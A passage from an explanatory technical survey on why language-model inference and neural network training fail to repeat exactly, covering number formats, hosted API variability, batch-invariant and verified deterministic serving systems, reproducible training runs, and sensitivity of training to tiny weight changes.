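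Wording varied much more than scores did. In BF16, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave at least two different outputs for 90 percent of the MATH500 questions, and both reasoning models did so for more than 99 percent. FP32 reduced these shares to between 2 and 9 percent across the four models. Differences also appeared later in FP32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the twelve outputs first differed, on average, at token 65 in BF16 and at token 1,826 in FP32.

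### The same GPU with a different number format

A company may run the same model in BF16 on one machine and in FP16 on another because of a software default. To isolate the effect of this change, Du and colleagues used the same GPU for both formats, ran one request at a time with greedy decoding, and stopped each answer at 256 tokens. Repeated runs within each format were bitwise identical, so any difference between the BF16 and FP16 outputs had to come from the format.

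Across six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the two formats gave different texts for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. The highest rates are unusual and come from some Qwen models that appear to become numerically unstable in FP16, which is a more serious fault than a near-tie. More typically, TinyLlama's texts differed for 59 percent of school mathematics problems and for 64 and 70 percent of the prompts in two programming benchmarks. When Du and colleagues ran both versions entirely in FP32, the texts matched for every prompt.

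They also recomputed the last step of the forward pass in FP32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. This raised the number of identical answers to the mathematics problems from 41 to 63 out of 100, which supports their view that near-ties cause many of the differences. The recomputation could not help with 29 of the 59 divergent answers, because the gap between the top two logits was above the threshold.

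Different wording often led to the same result. TinyLlama reached the same final number on 58 of the 100 problems, although its text matched on only 41. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical code in both formats for only 26 percent of problems, but the pass-or-fail result was the same for 97.6 percent, or all but four.

The same model did much worse on mathematics, where on 19 of 100 problems its answer was right in one format and wrong in the other. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the overall scores were almost the same, at 27 percent in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored higher on this test, at 66 percent, and only 2 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong. The number of texts that differ is therefore a poor predictor of how many results will change.

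### Hosted commercial models

Measurements on commercial services are harder to interpret because many providers no longer let users switch sampling off. *Wrong and More Confident*, a 2026 study in which language models took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting and that DeepSeek's R1 accepts but ignores it. In the study, R1 received the same prompt twice at "temperature zero" and gave two correct answers with different derivations, a difference that ordinary sampling alone could explain.

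Some services report the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which provide more direct evidence that the computation itself varies. The model computes these probabilities before it samples a token, so sampling cannot explain differences in them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and finding that the reported probabilities fluctuated between identical requests.

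The most detailed recent measurements come from Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, who tested seven models in October 2026, each through two services. The models had to decide whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, give a label such as "Satisfied", and quote their evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day for two days. These are some of the results for the first day, as the number of prompts on which at least one of the five runs differed:

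| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

None of the fourteen combinations of model and service repeated all its outputs exactly, and in twelve at least one label changed over the two days. Most of these figures mix sampling with numerical variation, because the OpenAI models and the newer Claude models could not be set to temperature zero and the setting had no effect on the Gemini models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without hidden reasoning. It was also the model that behaved differently on its two services, with the same version and settings on each, which suggests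 that how a company serves a model can determine how repeatable it is.

Testing on a single day can also be misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels were the same in all five runs on each day, but one or two changed from the first day to the second. Five matching runs are weak evidence in any case, since by Suzuki's calculation they only rule out a chance of change above 45 percent per run.

Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for this task, and so has an interest in showing that the alternatives vary. But outputs also varied in experiments on servers that the researchers controlled. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with eight senders submitting the prompts at once. With the standard kernels, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. *Same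 Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, repeated greedy requests 20 times each. All the answers matched when the server handled one request at a time, but with other traffic, four of twelve test conditions gave more than one answer.

Earlier tests at a nominal temperature of zero found large differences between providers in how much repeated runs varied. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) asked three models for exercise plans for six imaginary patients, 20 times per patient. GPT-4.1 wrote 120 different plans in 120 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 33.

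Fixing the seed does not reliably make a hosted model repeat its answers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that a hosted model at temperature 1 repeated none of four answers when the researchers sent the same request again with the same seed, while a server they controlled repeated 34 out of 34. Four is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

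### What the differences do to a benchmark comparison

A change in wording doesn't affect a benchmark that scores only the final answer, but it matters if the benchmark measures length or style, or if someone needs to check the reasoning or evidence. In all fourteen of Suzuki's tests, the cited passages changed on at least as many prompts as the label did, so a reviewer could see the same label twice with different passages cited for it.

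Changes in the final answer are more serious for researchers who compare models question by question. If they modified Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and also switched from BF16 to FP16 without noticing, they might report that their modification fixed ten problems and broke nine, when the change in number format alone could produce that result.

The average score changes less because gains and losses partly cancel. If a share f of the answers changes between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two scores on n questions has a standard deviation of √(f / n). For f = 19 percent, this is 4.4 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.4 on 1,000. Du and colleagues observed a difference of one point, which is smaller than one would usually expect from so many changed answers.

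Averaging several answers to each question also makes scores more repeatable. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per AIME'24 problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged between 54.2 and 55.2 percent on all six A100 configurations in BF16. With a single greedy run on each of the same configurations, its scores ranged from 37 to 53 percent.

The differences are also large for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They connected each model to its tools through each of two programs, and ran every combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage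 points. Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. With one of the two programs, Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Some of this variation may come from the tools, whose timing and output can also differ between runs.

In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only the file where it expected to find the code, and put its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

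Repeating a task can therefore raise the chance of solving it at least once, even at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service. With one of the two programs, it solved 35.4 percent of tasks per attempt and about 60 percent at least once in five attempts.

Agents can also vary in wording while taking the same actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 20 questions at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question, while Llama 3.1 70B followed an average of 2.3 different sequences per question. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the number of sequences for both models but did not change their accuracy.

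Researchers can calculate how many runs they need to tell a real improvement from this noise. If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs and the improvement is δ, each model needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² runs. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting an improvement of δ at 80 percent. With σ = 1.5 points, the middle value in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, each model needs 9 runs for a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers report only one run. Even 36 runs would only show which model does better on those 500 tasks, because repeating them doesn't measure how the models would do on other tasks.

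## Can exact repetition be guaranteed, and what does it cost?

A company that runs its own servers can make them repeat an answer exactly, as long as it keeps the hardware and software the same. The simplest way is to process one request at a time, but this makes a busy server far slower. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to process requests together in batches without changing the results.

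### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines designed batch-invariant kernels for the three operations whose order of addition can change. For RMSNorm, one core always computes the whole sum for a token, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the same kernel, with one tile size and one hardware instruction, handles every batch.

Attention was harder, because a kernel that never split the earlier text would make long conversations very slow. Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary. Their kernel always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, no matter how busy the GPU is. The software also puts new tokens into the KV cache before attention begins, so the pieces are the same no matter how much of the text was already cached.

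Summing in a fixed order is slower because no single order suits every batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a kernel that always splits its sums between cores does unnecessary work in large batches, while one that never splits them leaves cores idle in small batches.

To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard kernels took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard time. vLLM and SGLang, popular open-source programs for serving language models, have since added batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34 percent slowdown for SGLang.

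The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server, where slow requests hold up later ones. Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests a second and found that its deterministic mode raised the median time to finish a request from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests a second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds. Deterministic mode slows every user's requests, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. When only one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output still fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

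These figures partly reflect how much work programmers have put into the kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports negligible overhead for batch-invariant generation. Qin and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's programmers wrote two attention kernels. One gives each request to a single core and suits a full GPU, while the other spreads each request over several cores when the GPU would otherwise be partly idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any result. However, Gond and colleagues argue that fast batch-invariant kernels need extensive development for particular models and hardware.

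### Computing with more digits

Another approach is to let the order of addition vary but make the rounding differences too small to matter in most cases. Running a model entirely in FP32 does this, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32 by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before multiplying by them. The arithmetic is still done in FP32.

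LayerCast makes exact repetition likely but doesn't guarantee it. Two tokens' scores are rarely close enough for FP32 rounding to reverse their order, but it does happen, and up to 3.4 percent of answers diverged in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Those tests varied the GPU setup as well as the batch size, whereas batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee repetition when the hardware changes. LayerCast is therefore useful to researchers who want others to be able to check a benchmark score on different machines.

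### Checking the tokens after generating them

LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, adapts speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up language models. Normally, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them in parallel in one forward pass. This is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time.

LLM-42 uses the same model to generate tokens and to check them. The model first generates tokens with the standard kernels, in batches of any size. A checking pass then recomputes them, always processing the same number of tokens so that its order of addition never changes. If too few tokens remain at the end of an answer, the software adds dummy tokens to reach that number.

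Suppose the first token of an answer is settled and the model has drafted tokens two, three and four. If the check produces the same three tokens, the server accepts them, along with a fifth token that the check computes in the same pass. If the check produces a different third token, the server keeps the second token and the check's version of the third, discards the fourth, and continues from there. Each check produces at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The server also replaces the draft's entries in the KV cache with those from the check, because rounding differences left in the cache could change later tokens.

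Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking many at a time wastes more work when there is a mismatch. The server had to recompute 6.8 percent of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46 percent with 256. Gond and colleagues solve this by checking short stretches from several requests together.

Only the requests that need exact repetition go through these checks. In the test where one request in eleven needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode. Even when every request needed it, LLM-42 had higher total throughput than SGLang's mode in seven of eight tests and was 6 percent slower in the other. However, each check briefly pauses all the requests on the server, and a new turn in a conversation cannot reuse the cache from earlier turns.

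### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps most of the standard kernels and fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt on its own, then generates tokens in batches that it always pads to the maximum size with dummy entries. In a test with 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

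Processing prompts one at a time can create a queue, and a nearly empty server still has to do the work of a full batch. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a system that pads prompts to a fixed length and processes them together. One version had more than twice the throughput of vLLM's batch-invariant mode and took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. The system's guarantee applies to a single batch size, so changing that size may change the results.

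These methods also require each kernel to repeat its own results, and Qi and colleagues found one that didn't. They ran the same prompt several times on an H100 GPU, with no other requests, and got different texts with the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. At one point, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which let another token overtake it. The texts became identical when they turned this kernel off. This is an exception to Thinking Machines' claim that the forward pass always repeats exactly for the same batch, so an operator who wants a guarantee has to test each kernel.

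### A definition that covers the whole server

Besides varying its batches, a server may process a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks, and it may reuse cached results from an earlier request or compute them again. It may also process the same token as part of a prompt in one run and generate it as output in another. The definition of deterministic inference that Qin and colleagues published in September 2026 covers all of these variations.

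Formally, each request's output is a list (ℓ₁, y₁), (ℓ₂, y₂), …, where ℓᵢ is the complete set of logits at position i and yᵢ is the chosen token. If two requests have the same prompt, initial sampler state and configuration, the shorter list must match the beginning of the longer one bit for bit.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard, each with two attention kernels: FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a token and processing it as part of a prompt, and in 13 of 14 comparisons between fresh and cached results.

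On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations failed in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched:

| Deterministic mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in chunks (of 90) | Generated or in prompt (of 384) | Fresh or cached (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
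| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Some of the failures came from Gemma's "local window", which limits some layers to recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether to apply the window, and this decision also affects how it divides up the sums. One user's long text can therefore change the rounding in another user's answer, even if the number of requests stays the same.

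A single different bit in any logit counts as a failure here, so many of these mismatches might not change the text. Qin and colleagues also stress that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since the modes may not guarantee an exact match. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and guarantees only that batch size and the order of requests won't affect the output. Its list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Still, the failures with different batches show why a mode should be tested on the model in question rather than trusted because of its name.

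### What the proof establishes

Qin and colleagues wrote a server program, Vosti, to satisfy their definition. It passed all 5,488 comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models. Tests can cover only some of the possible cases, so the researchers also wrote a proof that a computer can check.

The proof is by induction on the number of tokens generated. Two requests begin with the same prompt and sampler state. Whenever their texts so far are the same, they get the same logits, so the sampler chooses the same token and moves to the same new state. The texts are then still the same, and the argument repeats for the next token.

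Most of the work is proving that the same text always gives the same logits. Qin and colleagues show that every entry in the KV cache equals, bit for bit, what the model would compute for that text with an empty cache, however the server shares, moves or deletes entries. A separate program checks that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever else is in the batch.

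The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU carry out the kernels as written, and that the two parts of the proof fit together correctly. It also assumes that certain numbers in attention stay finite, but Vosti does not check this while running. The proof is about 65,000 lines, for about 14,000 lines of code.

Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the standard modes of both programs. It runs only on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models.

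### What the guarantee leaves out

Qin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover other types of GPU, number formats, kernels or compiler versions, so an operator who wants to repeat an answer years later has to keep the old hardware and software, or an exact equivalent. CoRun's guarantee has similar exclusions and also requires the same number of GPUs. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that remove that requirement by adding partial results in a fixed tree, however many GPUs share the work.

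The guarantee also does not cover correctness. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that returns zero for every logit and always chooses the same token, which still satisfies the definition.

An agent that uses outside tools can vary between runs even if its model doesn't. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, part of the documentation for the training program verl, warns that tool calls take different amounts of time in different runs, so nobody can fix the order in which requests reach the server. It recommends single-turn tasks for anyone who needs bitwise repetition.

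### What exact repetition makes possible

Exact repetition makes debugging easier. If identical runs can differ, a programmer who sees a new output after editing the code can't tell whether the edit caused it. With exact repetition, the difference must come from a change in the code, the input or the machine. Exact repetition also helps in an audit, because an investigator who has the prompt, the seed and the original setup can regenerate a disputed answer without knowing how busy the server was at the time. If the text comes out differently, either the records are wrong or the setup has changed.

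Exact repetition is also useful in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest version assumes that the model being trained has the same probabilities, or "policy", as the model that wrote the answers. But usually one program generates the answers and another does the training, and the two round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities even from identical weights.

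A common measure of this gap is the KL divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two programs' probabilities for token i. It is zero only if all the probabilities match. For example, with two possible tokens, the divergence is about 0.001 if one program gives each token 50 percent and the other gives them 52.2 and 47.8 percent.

Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When they ignored the gap between the two programs' probabilities, the divergence spiked around step 318 and the model's scores collapsed. When they used importance weighting, a correction based on the ratio of those probabilities, the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes and training went smoothly. When they made the two programs match to the last bit, the divergence was exactly zero throughout and training went smoothly without a correction.

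The third method required changes to the training program as well as deterministic inference. It removed the cause of the problem, but importance weighting also prevented the collapse. The experiment shows that a mismatch can ruin training and that exact agreement is one way to avoid this. One run of each method is not enough to show that exact agreement works better than importance weighting.

### Is exact repetition the wrong goal?

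*Stochastic CHAOS*, published in January 2026 partly as a reply to Thinking Machines, argues that exact repetition should not be the default goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and on this view a single fixed answer hides most of what the model can do. The paper recommends distributional reproducibility instead, but accepts that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, regression testing and reinforcement learning.

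Its best argument is about rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability q. If users ask k times with sampling on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 1 percent and k = 16, this is about 15 percent. A tester who uses greedy decoding sees only one answer, and if it is harmless, the tester records no risk. The same formula applies to abilities, because a model whose greedy answer is wrong may often give the right one when sampled.

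This argument is mathematically sound, but the paper's numbers support it only weakly. The captions of two of its main tables, on reasoning and on harmful answers, refer to simulated values or simulations, so those figures can't count as measurements of real models. Another comparison uses a vote over ten sampled answers to each question but only one answer from greedy decoding, so any advantage could come from having more answers.

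Exact repetition does not require greedy decoding, contrary to another assumption in the argument. SGLang's deterministic mode, as Gond and colleagues describe it, can sample at any temperature by adding a pseudo-random amount to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The amount is −ln(−ln u), where u is a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes from the seed. At temperature 1, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the values of u are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. The totals are 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37, so the software selects the second token. The same seed always gives this result, while another seed may select a different token.

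A tester can therefore run a deterministic server with 300 different seeds. If 1 percent of sampled answers are harmful, the tester has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the same as on any other server. With exact repetition, the tester can then rerun the seed that produced the harmful answer and study how it happened. Zhao and colleagues add that the random numbers must be tied to the request and not to its position in the batch, since that position can change while the server is processing the request.

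Rounding variation would be a poor substitute for sampling. With greedy decoding, it mostly switches between tokens that are almost tied, so it would hardly ever select a token with a probability of 1 percent.

*Stochastic CHAOS* also raises the concern that exact repetition lets an attacker who has found a harmful prompt reuse it with the same result. This is a real risk if the service uses greedy decoding or lets users choose the seed. An operator can avoid this risk by drawing a secret seed for each request and storing it. Users then get varied answers, and the operator can still repeat any of them.

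The paper has a stronger case against making exact repetition the default for everyone, because that would impose slower methods on users who don't need it. It is also right that a single answer is a poor test, and a deterministic server makes it easier to rely on one by mistake. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the program's deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another, so a tester who sends the same prompt 300 times without changing the seed will get the same answer each time.

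## Does repeating a training run give the same network?

Two runs of the same training program usually end with different weights. Programmers can make the runs match exactly, but this takes more than fixing the random seed, and it slows training. When runs don't match, the networks tend to have almost the same average accuracy but answer many individual questions differently.

### What has to stay the same

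Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the program runs a forward pass on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. In its simplest form, the update is w ← w − ηg, where w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The next step starts from the new weights, so a difference in one step carries over into all the later ones.

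To repeat a run exactly, a programmer has to fix:

- the initial weights, which a random generator normally draws
- the order of the training examples, which the program usually shuffles
- data augmentation, meaning random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image
- dropout and similar methods, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training
- the kernels and the order in which they add numbers
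- the type of hardware
- the parallel layout, meaning how many GPUs share the work and how they combine their results

Seeds can fix the first four. Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that programmers cannot seed the kernels. Programmers can only switch the kernels' variation on or off, and switching it off in NVIDIA's cuDNN library reduced speed by about 15 percent.

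Runs with the same seed can therefore still differ. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that, in experiments on small language models, reruns of one seeded configuration differed in loss by up to about 0.02 because of the kernels. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. A difference of 0.02 means these probabilities typically differ by about 2 percent, for example, 50 versus 51 percent. In a less stable setup, the same variation could decide whether training stalled.

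Changing the hardware has a similar effect. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics study, a paused run normally resumed with the same bits. But one run moved from an A100 GPU to an A10 and back, and each move introduced a small numerical jump.

### Why the backward pass is harder to repeat

In attention, the network compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much each earlier token contributes. According to *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one core normally computes the whole sum for a query in the forward pass, and training batches are so large that other long sums rarely need splitting either.

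In the backward pass of attention, the gradient for a key sums contributions from all the queries that used it, and the gradient for a query sums contributions from all its keys. Kernels usually give each core its own block of keys, so the sum for a key stays on one core, but the sum for a query needs contributions from many cores. The fastest kernels combine these contributions with atomic adds, so thread timing causes variation in training, although it is not the main cause of variation on inference servers.

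A deterministic kernel makes the cores take turns. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, this reduces the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. Qiang and colleagues found that much of the loss comes from cores waiting to add to the same sum, and they avoid this by starting each core on a different block of queries. With four cores and four blocks, the first core takes the blocks in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 and the second in the order 1, 2, 3, 0, so two cores never need the same block at once. Their schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a smaller penalty, of up to 25 percent, for the newer FlashAttention-4.

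DeepSeek's programmers removed the atomic adds from their attention kernel by giving each core its own storage space, then adding the subtotals in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several GPUs wrote results into one shared space, and each result's position depended on which arrived first. The programmers now fix the order in advance and keep each GPU's results separate. *DeepSeek-V4* gives debugging as a main reason, for example when the loss suddenly jumps.

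### A training run that other people can replay

A deterministic mode usually gives repeatable results on only one type of machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose training steps anyone can repeat bit for bit on different hardware, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The company Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs. An earlier version of the software, described in the 2025 paper *Verde*, supported exact repetition only for programs that run on a single GPU.

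The software adds the terms of every sum in the same order on all hardware. It also has to remove other differences between chips. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so the software always uses two. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and the software makes all of them do this. Its random generator computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how many cores share the work.

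The training data are one numbered sequence of text windows. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 10 goes to GPU 10 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 2 in a cluster of four, but it belongs to the same training step in both. The GPUs then combine their gradients in a fixed order. A single machine can follow the same order by doing each GPU's share in turn.

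After each step, the software computed a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if any bit of the training state changed. When engineering problems interrupted the run, as they did several times, the team restarted from a saved copy and used the hashes to check that the repeated steps matched the originals. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few. If the checks covered every step and all matched, they would show that the published data and recipe produced the model, with no hidden additions, though the data could still be biased.

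Repeatability made training much slower. On the full cluster, the repeatable software processed 217,000 tokens a second without hashing and 169,000 with it, compared with 1.14 million for ordinary PyTorch software. The gap would have been wider if the repeatable version had not done much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which is faster than the BF16 used in the PyTorch version. With both in BF16, PyTorch was 12 times as fast on a single eight-GPU machine. Partly because of this slowdown, Open-1B received only a tenth as much training text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and it scored lower on standard tests, with an average of 25.4 against 31.9.

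### Changing one bit of one weight

If two training runs don't match exactly, the size of the first difference hardly matters. Summers and Dinneen showed this in 2021 by training a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks, varying only that source. The average accuracy was about 90 percent.

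They then fixed every source of nondeterminism and changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that FP32 allows. In one example, the weight went from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
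| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying everything at once produced hardly more disagreement than varying one bit. Fixing the seeds but letting the kernels vary therefore removes almost none of the variation, even though the kernels changed the output by only 0.003 percent in a test of a single operation.

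In one pair of networks that started one bit apart, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to about 0.1 points, and both networks were roughly 90 percent accurate.

The result was similar for a small language model and for a larger set of photographs, but not for MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. There, networks that started one bit apart disagreed on 0.30 percent of images, compared with 0.56 percent when everything varied. Linear models, which have no hidden layers, have a loss with a single valley, and runs that started one bit apart stayed extremely close together throughout training. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

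In language models, too, combining sources of randomness produces less variation than adding their separate effects would. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss for models with 300 million parameters as 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. The measurements are rough because each group had only five models.

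### When a small change stops mattering

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how the effect of a small change depends on when in training it happens. They trained a network for a certain time, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic kernels. Without the change to the weights, the two copies finished identical, so any difference at the end had to come from that change.

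Their main measure was the loss barrier, which compares two networks by blending their weights:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)], for α between 0 and 1

Here θ and θ′ are the final weights of the two copies and ℓ is the loss on the training data. At α = 0.5, each weight in the blend is the average of the corresponding weights in the two copies. The subtracted terms give the loss the blend would have if loss changed linearly from one copy to the other. Suppose both copies have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend, halfway between them, has a loss of 1.6. The barrier is then 1.5, so the two networks lie in separate valleys of the loss. Kwok and colleagues treat networks with no barrier between them as lying in the same valley.

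The main experiment used a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 percent of their initial size led to large barriers, and changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. The network quickly became more stable, and the same changes produced much smaller barriers when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training (125 of 25,000 steps). After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10 percent of the weights' initial size produced any barrier.

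Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches, and making the network wider and shallower each improved stability. Combining the slower learning rate increase with a wider network reduced the barriers further but didn't eliminate them for changes made at the very beginning of training.

Networks that have already been trained once (pre-trained) are far more stable during fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. But more pre-training doesn't always help. On two language tasks, versions of the language model BERT pre-trained for 2 million steps had larger barriers after fine-tuning than versions pre-trained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps. OLMo, a newer model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable in some cases. Kwok and colleagues suggest that heavy pre-training may fit a model too closely to its original data and make it brittle, but they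 didn't test this.

Summers and Dinneen's results seem to contradict the idea that training is sensitive only at the beginning. When they let a source of randomness vary only after 50 identical epochs, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it varied from the start. One difference is that their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change, but the choice of measure probably matters more. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even continuing randomness stopped producing barriers after the first few epochs, and they note that networks with no barrier between them can still classify individual examples differently. Training can therefore settle into one valley early, while the network's classifications of individual examples can still change until much later.

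### Is this chaos?

The "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaotic systems, in which small differences typically grow exponentially for a while. A standard approximation puts the distance between two runs after t steps at no more than ‖ε‖e^(λt), where ‖ε‖ is the size of the initial change and λ is a growth rate related to the Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.01, the distance could grow by a factor of 2.7 every 100 steps. Halving the initial change would halve the later distance.

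Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for large and small initial changes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under the formula the distance would be proportional to the initial change. Tiny changes can have large effects in training, but those effects do not grow at a constant exponential rate.

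This doesn't rule out a short burst of exponential growth early in training. The accuracy gap between Summers and Dinneen's two networks grew thirteenfold from the first epoch to the second and more than fourfold from the second to the third. But this is a single pair of runs, and the learning rate was still rising, which could also have sped up the growth.

### Do different weights mean different behaviour?

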